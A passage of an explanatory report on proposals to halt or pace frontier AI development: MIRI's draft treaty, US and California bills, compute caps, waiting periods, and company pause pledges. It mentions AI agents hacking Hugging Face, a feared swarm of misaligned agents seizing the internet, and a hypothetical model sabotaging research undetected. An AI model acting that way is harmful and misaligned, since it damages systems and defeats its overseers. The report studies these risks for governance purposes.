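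In the middle band, developers would have to submit their code, their data and an estimate of the compute to the Coalition Technical Body, an international staff of specialists, before training starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so a French start-up training a modest translation model would need permission from both countries. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and could let such projects exceed the ceiling. To make these rules enforceable, states would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into monitored facilities.

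Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running partly because, in August 2025, using them did not obviously seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption is weaker now, since Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. The treaty would ban much of that research, but checking what a model is working on is harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. A treaty signed today would therefore need some of the intrusive monitoring that its drafters hoped to avoid by acting early. This supports their warning about delay, and it also means the 2025 text is no longer enough.

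### The ban on research

A limit on compute doesn't stop people from finding better algorithms, which can bring sudden jumps in progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

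- methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training models across scattered sites, where inspectors could miss them
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, publish or teach. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Each state would need an agency with the power to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors inside organisations that might be tempted to do such research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred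 are critical.

The plan's restrictions on research would alarm most academics, since a professor could break the law by teaching a seminar on efficient training. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they are not excited about it. But they argue that AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so a treaty that limits only one will fail. They hope to keep the ban narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI.

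The first half of that reply is convincing, but the second half is hard to reconcile with the restrictions on chips. By their own count, the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, though only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. Some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make phone chips, so banning improvements to them would hold back phones too.

A ban on teaching machine learning methods would surely also be challenged as a violation of the right to free speech. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that law violates the right to free speech. It might have done so after the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from explaining the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government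 dropped the case. A ban on teaching machine learning methods would affect many more people than the 1946 law does.

### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would govern the treaty. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could attend some discussions by invitation, but an amendment would take effect once the Council agreed, even if every other party to the treaty objected. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects who has power over AI and lets the treaty adapt quickly. Other states would join partly because the treaty would cut off AI chips to states that stayed out.

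The United States and China would still need other countries to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

The Council in MIRI's draft works by consensus, so the ban and its existing limits stay in place when members disagree. Under the conditional treaty, by contrast, Heron's developer could carry on while the institutes were undecided.

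Either of the two governments could keep the ban in place forever, because the treaty has unlimited duration and none of its fifteen articles states a condition for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their commentary, including years of demonstrated success in alignment research and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. They defend a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They argue that leaders can shorten a halt designed to last decades, while one designed to last five years might end too soon. This is a reasonable argument for a long halt, but it doesn't address the risk that one government will refuse to lift the ban for reasons unrelated to safety, such as being behind in AI.

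### The triggers inside the halt

MIRI's draft still contains triggers. If the technical body finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" while monitoring an approved run, it can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. It can also test finished models and use the results to propose higher or lower thresholds. When a delay would be a security risk, its Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

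Somebody therefore still has to judge whether test results show danger, and "worrisome" is no more precise than the conditional treaty's "unacceptable risk." But a wrong decision should matter less under this treaty, because nearly all the models in question are small. Missing a warning sign in a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP is probably a less serious mistake than missing one in Heron.

### Enforcement, including by force

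A state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

Article XII lets any party sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centre if there is credible evidence that someone is using it to try to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. Force must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker must publicly explain its reasons and stop once the threat is gone, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. States that never signed or have left the treaty can also be targeted. A state that leaves must first give a year's notice and give up its large chip clusters.

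Scher and colleagues argue that governments frightened of superintelligence would attack such projects anyway, and that explicit rules would deter violations and limit abuse. They cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Because the United States and China have them, a threat to bomb a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would be less believable and far more dangerous.

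The milder measures are also weakest against the United States and China, the countries most able to build superintelligence. A challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. Either could probably also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The other might still discover a secret project through its spies or the routine monitoring of declared sites, but it would then have few responses stronger than diplomatic pressure and short of force.

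### The costs its drafters concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty, the world would miss out on the benefits of more capable AI and the United States would give up its lead. They also say that inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and that industry and financial markets would lose money.

The treaty would also give governments new ways to watch researchers and control computing, which an authoritarian leader could abuse. Scher and colleagues think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence if there is no treaty. This comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is coming fairly soon, since anyone who doubts that will think the treaty accepts a certain harm from surveillance to prevent a speculative dictatorship.

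### A route in stages

According to Scher and colleagues, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to any of this. They outline a six-stage path, which they call hypothetical.

In the first stage, the two governments declare that neither will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they start tracking chips. In the second, they set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

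Arms control has usually worked this way, but the approach is in tension with the case against waiting. The first two stages don't limit training, so companies could spend years developing stronger models while diplomats built trust. MIRI also expects that a crisis or near miss could finally move governments to act. In that case, the halt would still depend on a warning, even though the treaty didn't require one.

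### From a treaty to a bill in Congress

Miotti now leads ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an opinion piece for Time on 23 September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Much of the argument depends on there having been warnings already. If the incidents of the past few months were warnings and development continued anyway, it is hard to see why the next one would stop it.

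On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

Superintelligence was hard to define. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model the day the two announced the bill, and Axios reported that the company's president thought it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The ban could therefore have covered a product already on sale. The text introduced three weeks later covers only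 systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

MIRI's draft relies only on a version of the second test. Nobody could run that test safely, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

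The bill's pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times MIRI's ceiling. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This exit condition is unusually definite, but it depends only on setting up the department. A keen administration could meet it within a year without any progress in alignment research, and a hostile Congress could delay it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls "the corporate death penalty".

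Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. He does want a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary. To address the concern about acting alone, the bill makes international agreements an aim of American policy. In an interview reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), Sanders compared negotiating such agreements to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. But the American ban would apply whether or not China agreed to one. If MIRI's estimate of a six-month lead is about right, the bill would delay superintelligence very little unless international talks succeeded.

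Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

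## Slowing development by law and agreement without stopping it

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Their request was milder than the ban Sanders and Casar introduced two months later, which would restrain those companies. According to Fortune (2026), the tools were for slowing down if that ever became necessary, so people could sign without believing that it already was.

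The signatories of the open letter included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The programmer Simon Willison gives the total as 1,324. A tally in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The best-known researchers signed at a higher rate than their colleagues.

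The signatories were worried about competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be needed but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

### Amodei's case for slowing now

By September, Amodei had concluded that it was time to slow AI development down. One reason was that AI had been advancing far faster since the summer, mostly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

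Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn more from the ways today's models go wrong, and an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei wants that extra time with models that are already somewhat dangerous, while MIRI wants to stop before dangerous models exist.

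Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, roughly the same access as its own employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

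In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but without them a company that slowed down would have to take its rivals' word that they were doing the same.

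### Five principles for a law

In an essay that June, Amodei had already compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and called for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. But in October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and thought the draft might even make it legally harder to block the release of a dangerous model.

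The principles that Amodei published in November are more demanding:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, must test frontier models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- The law paces the frontier of AI more generally.

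The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for this, to avoid arbitrary or secretive decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) supports this power on behalf of the AI Futures Project, but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor.

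Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that obeyed the new federal law would also remain liable for harm it caused through carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both conditions, though he considers Anthropic's own safety practices woefully inadequate.

### Waiting periods

AI companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to speed up calculations on their chips, and Amodei does not want to ban that. The other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei would draw a line between the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the period substantially.

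Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March and the waiting period is 90 days. Until 30 May, the company can test and sell Heron, but its researchers have to use an older model when they work on making future models more capable. If Heron has a hidden tendency to sabotage research, evaluators have three months to detect it before Heron can work on its successor.

The rule restricts the company more as development speeds up. If the company finishes a new model every six months, its researchers have to do without the newest one about half the time. If the cycle shrinks to 30 days, the three newest models are always off limits. The phrase "significantly more capable" is a weakness, since a company might improve its model in many small steps and argue that none was significant.

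Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the period could grow over time. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a longer wait of perhaps nine months.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is more accurate, and he wants the car to stop. Slowing down helps only if the driver can then see the edge in time, and Amodei's plan relies on evaluators to spot the danger.

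### Caps on AI research compute

A waiting period restricts which models can help with research, while an AI research compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company can use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of 15 percent in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* and describe how a company could show it was complying.

The company first logs every job on its chips, including how long it ran and on what kind of chip. It converts the hours into a common unit, because some chips do more in an hour than others. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. A job that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capability work. The company publishes the totals and an independent auditor verifies them. If capability work is over the cap, the company moves chips to other uses.

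In one illustration, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability work and 19 percent for serving customers. Under the cap, those shares become 19 and 51 percent. The company then has more computing power to sell, so the cap should be cheaper than a rule that left chips idle.

Because the cap is a share, it weakens as the company buys more chips. With a little over four times as many chips, the company in the illustration could do as much capability work under a 15 percent cap as it did before at 64 percent. A regulator who wanted to keep progress slow would have to keep lowering the cap.

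A company could also abuse the sorting by labeling capability work as safety research. Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid that problem in an earlier version. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, and would publish nearly all the code and outputs from the safety share. A company would have little reason to hide capability work there if its rivals could read the results. In supplements to the newer proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

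They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would gain about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put something more durable in place.

### Blocking a model until its safety case is accepted

Waiting periods and compute caps slow safe and dangerous models alike. A regulator could instead bar a developer from training or deploying a stronger model until assessors accepted a safety case for that step. Under this rule, Heron would have had to wait while the institute was undecided.

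Amodei leans towards this approach. Compared with Lifland, he sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", and less in compute caps.

In August, Lifland and colleagues had called a version of this their best guess at the ideal system. Gan discusses one example, a limit of 1 percent a month on existential risk. Under such a limit, companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient, and they could advance whenever they had a strong safety case. But the system would take longer to prepare, and because risk assessment is subjective, an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with it. By December, the AI Futures Project was arguing that safety cases were the wrong basis for pacing development at present.

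### What the bills would let an official do

Three bills in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and that none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much an official could do and when.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. An official who had doubts about Heron could keep it off the market by withholding approval. But a release licence does not by itself control how the company uses the model internally.

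Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standard, so an official could block Heron as dangerous but could not cite such a standard that Heron had failed. Both bills leave testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency halt orders. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

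The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. It would empower the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI security institute, to make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as a compute cap. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

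The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. That is longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a swarm could take over the internet.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, July 2026), but he has not joined Trahan's revised version. Since a new Congress begins on 3 January, supporters will almost certainly have to start again with all three.

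California could act sooner. SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in December, would impose a compute cap and a waiting period on the largest developers from 1 April 2027. The text does not yet specify the level of the cap or the length of the wait. The waiting period would restart whenever a company changed a model's weights, so even small updates would trigger it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, and they have advised one of the organisations sponsoring it.

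Models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less would be exempt, however, and algorithms are improving so fast that a new model below that line may beat the older, larger ones that the waiting period allows. Start-ups could use the newest models as customers without waiting, and companies might benefit from the start-ups' research. Independent checks on reported compute would begin only in October 2028. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a discussion draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act would, if passed, override state laws on model development for three years.

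### Plan A and the disagreement over China

The AI Futures Project sees domestic laws mainly as a way to gain time for an international agreement. Its proposal for such an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lifland and colleagues describe as an international effort to pace the frontier within a broader package of policies. They use "pace" to mean controlling when developers may build models above a given level of capability. They think the domestic measures for slowing development could also work internationally, with some changes.

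MIRI's draft treaty, which the Project calls Plan S, would hold new models below a fixed ceiling, whereas Plan A would let capabilities keep rising at a controlled rate. Lifland and colleagues see a benefit in advancing when it is safe, because people then have more time with capable models that can help with safety research and improve institutions. A halt would give up that help, but governments would not have to judge one new frontier model after another.

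Plan A and Plan S might look similar in practice for a long time. Lifland would accept either and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The overriding goal is that nobody builds an existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to do so safely. If learning how took decades, Plan A would have to keep the most dangerous models off limits for as long as Plan S would.

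Amodei expects to need much less time, and this explains most of the disagreement over what to do first. He calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not be built safely. His plan includes coordination with China, but he gives it little space in November, and Lifland infers that he thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough.

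That would be a reasonable strategy if a year or two of extra research were enough and the United States could wait that long without losing its lead. But MIRI put the American lead at about six months. Amodei therefore also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which aim to restrain China. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

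Lifland does not think the American lead over China is nearly long enough. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead, while looking for ways to slow China down.

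## Pledges by AI companies to pause themselves

In the summer of 2026, while Congress was still debating bills, OpenAI paused some of its own work. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI did not need a statute, a treaty or China's agreement to do this.

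### The case for acting alone

Companies argue for pledges on the basis of expertise as well as speed. The people who train a model usually know best what it can almost do and which tests have become too easy to be informative. They can use that knowledge to set the conditions that would trigger a pause, and can revise those conditions within weeks.

Trying out a rule also shows whether anyone can follow it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests that would warn of a dangerous capability while it was still a sixfold increase in training away. After a year, the company admitted that it could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead with its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). If Congress had written the same margin into law in 2023, developers would have had a legal duty that none of them knew how to meet.

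At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Amodei presented Anthropic's policy to governments as a prototype for regulation but said it was not a substitute. Companies would improve on each other's policies, and governments could then turn the best parts into testing and auditing rules. He called this a "race to the top". If one company adopts a good safety practice, its rivals may copy it to avoid looking careless to customers and recruits. The first company then loses its advantage, but the industry becomes safer.

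OpenAI published its own policy three months after Anthropic. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and credits Meta with helping to inspire its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI intends its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy that law and the European Union's code of practice.

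But the California law doesn't require a framework to include a promise to pause. Competition and legislation have led many more companies to write safety policies than to commit to pausing.

### How Anthropic's original pledge worked

Anthropic based its 2023 policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Each level had its own safeguards against theft of the model's weights and misuse of the finished product.

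Under these rules, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Training could continue if the safeguards were ready when a model reached the next level.

If Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, had been trained under this policy, Anthropic would have tested it after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear. If Heron passed a test at 10²⁴ FLOP, it should have been safe up to 6 × 10²⁴. The next test was due by 4 × 10²⁴, so even in the worst case the company could have increased effective compute by another 50 percent before it had to finish the safeguards or stop.

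Under this design, a company that prepares its safeguards early enough never has to pause. Supporters consider that a strength, because the threat of a pause gives everyone in the company a reason to finish the safety work on time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still counts this pressure as one of the policy's past successes. The weakness is that people in the company also decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and they know what the company would lose by pausing.

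The promise also became looser over time. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen it substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The same revision extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after the company had missed a deadline by three days. Anthropic said that rushing tests makes them worse. This is plausible, but a company that simply found the rule inconvenient could say the same, and outsiders have little way to tell which was the real reason.

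In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to make a similar promise together, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and announced at a summit in Seoul. The signatories came from several countries and included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later.

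Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation could keep the risk below them, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish frameworks explaining all this before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

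This is a risk threshold in the sense used earlier, since safeguards count towards the result. The wording is strong and makes no exception for a company whose rivals move ahead. But each company defines "intolerable" for itself. Governments were to have some input into the thresholds "as appropriate", but no one outside the company has to agree that a risk is tolerable. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they published their reasons. A company could therefore honour the commitments by setting a threshold so high that it never expected to reach it.

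### OpenAI's framework and the Astra pause

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level makes existing dangers significantly worse and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, progress equal to a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

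For each Critical level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let the company end the halt by writing the standard down. Elsewhere, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so the promise is stronger than that sentence suggests. Still, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that they work.

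Astra was the first model to which the Critical level was applied. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while staff secured the computers it would use and tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

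OpenAI also extended its monitoring. If an alert suggests a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards were now sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

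OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is the best example so far of a company's threshold changing what it did. OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its new security rules, so Astra's development slowed but did not stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise described the framework as requiring a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided when it had done enough.

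In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, with Astra already under suspicion, OpenAI was still rewriting it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI nevertheless relied on the framework when it released Astra, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites the framework as the reason the model needed safeguards even for internal use.

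### If a rival moves ahead

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

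There is a good argument for such a clause when anyone can download a model that helps people build a weapon, because withholding a similar one then protects nobody. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is only a little less safe or is available to few people, because a second dangerous model then gives attackers another model whose filters they can try to defeat. The final condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company. If that company has almost none, OpenAI could have very few and still be more protective.

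Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic issued four versions between February and May 2026), so comparisons between them need dates. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its response to a dangerous model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold", which does not commit it to a pause. It also described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September 2025, it extended its safety reviews to a case that many pledges do not cover, the large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

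Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 called for the company to "stop development" of a model that reached its critical threshold if Meta could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. A model would not meet that condition if a rival's model already made the same attack possible, so Meta hardly needed a separate clause about competitors.

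In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, xAI set numerical limits for release. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests, for example, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The company also said it would temporarily shut down a running system if leaving it on would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. These provisions cover the release and operation of models, so xAI could keep training a model that failed both tests. It also reserved the right to release a model that failed a test if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

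All these companies signed the Seoul commitments, which have no exception for competition. The companies' clauses on rivals are compatible with those commitments only if "intolerable risk" means the risk that one company adds when others are already taking risks. That may be a sensible way for a single company to make decisions, but if every company reasons like this, each can find its own contribution small while the total risk becomes intolerable.

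### A typical pledge in five answers

The details differ, but a pledge of the kind that Anthropic made in 2023 and OpenAI made in 2025 answers the five questions roughly as follows:

1. **What triggers the pause?** The company's tests show, or fail to rule out, a dangerous capability for which it does not yet have the required safeguards.
2. **Who decides?** The company's executives. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
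3. **What must stop?** Release of the model and, at the highest levels, its further development. Work on other models usually continues.
4. **What ends the pause?** The company decides that its safeguards are good enough.
5. **What happens if the company does not comply?** It may face bad publicity and complaints from its own staff. In California, it can also be fined for breaking its published framework, but it can change the framework.

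Even a company that keeps such a pledge stops only its own work. If its rivals carry on, one of them will probably develop the same dangerous capability within months.

### Coordinated pausing

In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its policy, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Coordinated pausing*. The paper proposes a way to make the other companies pause too when one gets a bad test result. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

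Their scheme has five steps. Developers, or auditors acting for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. Other developers hear about the result and pause similar work. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one it failed.

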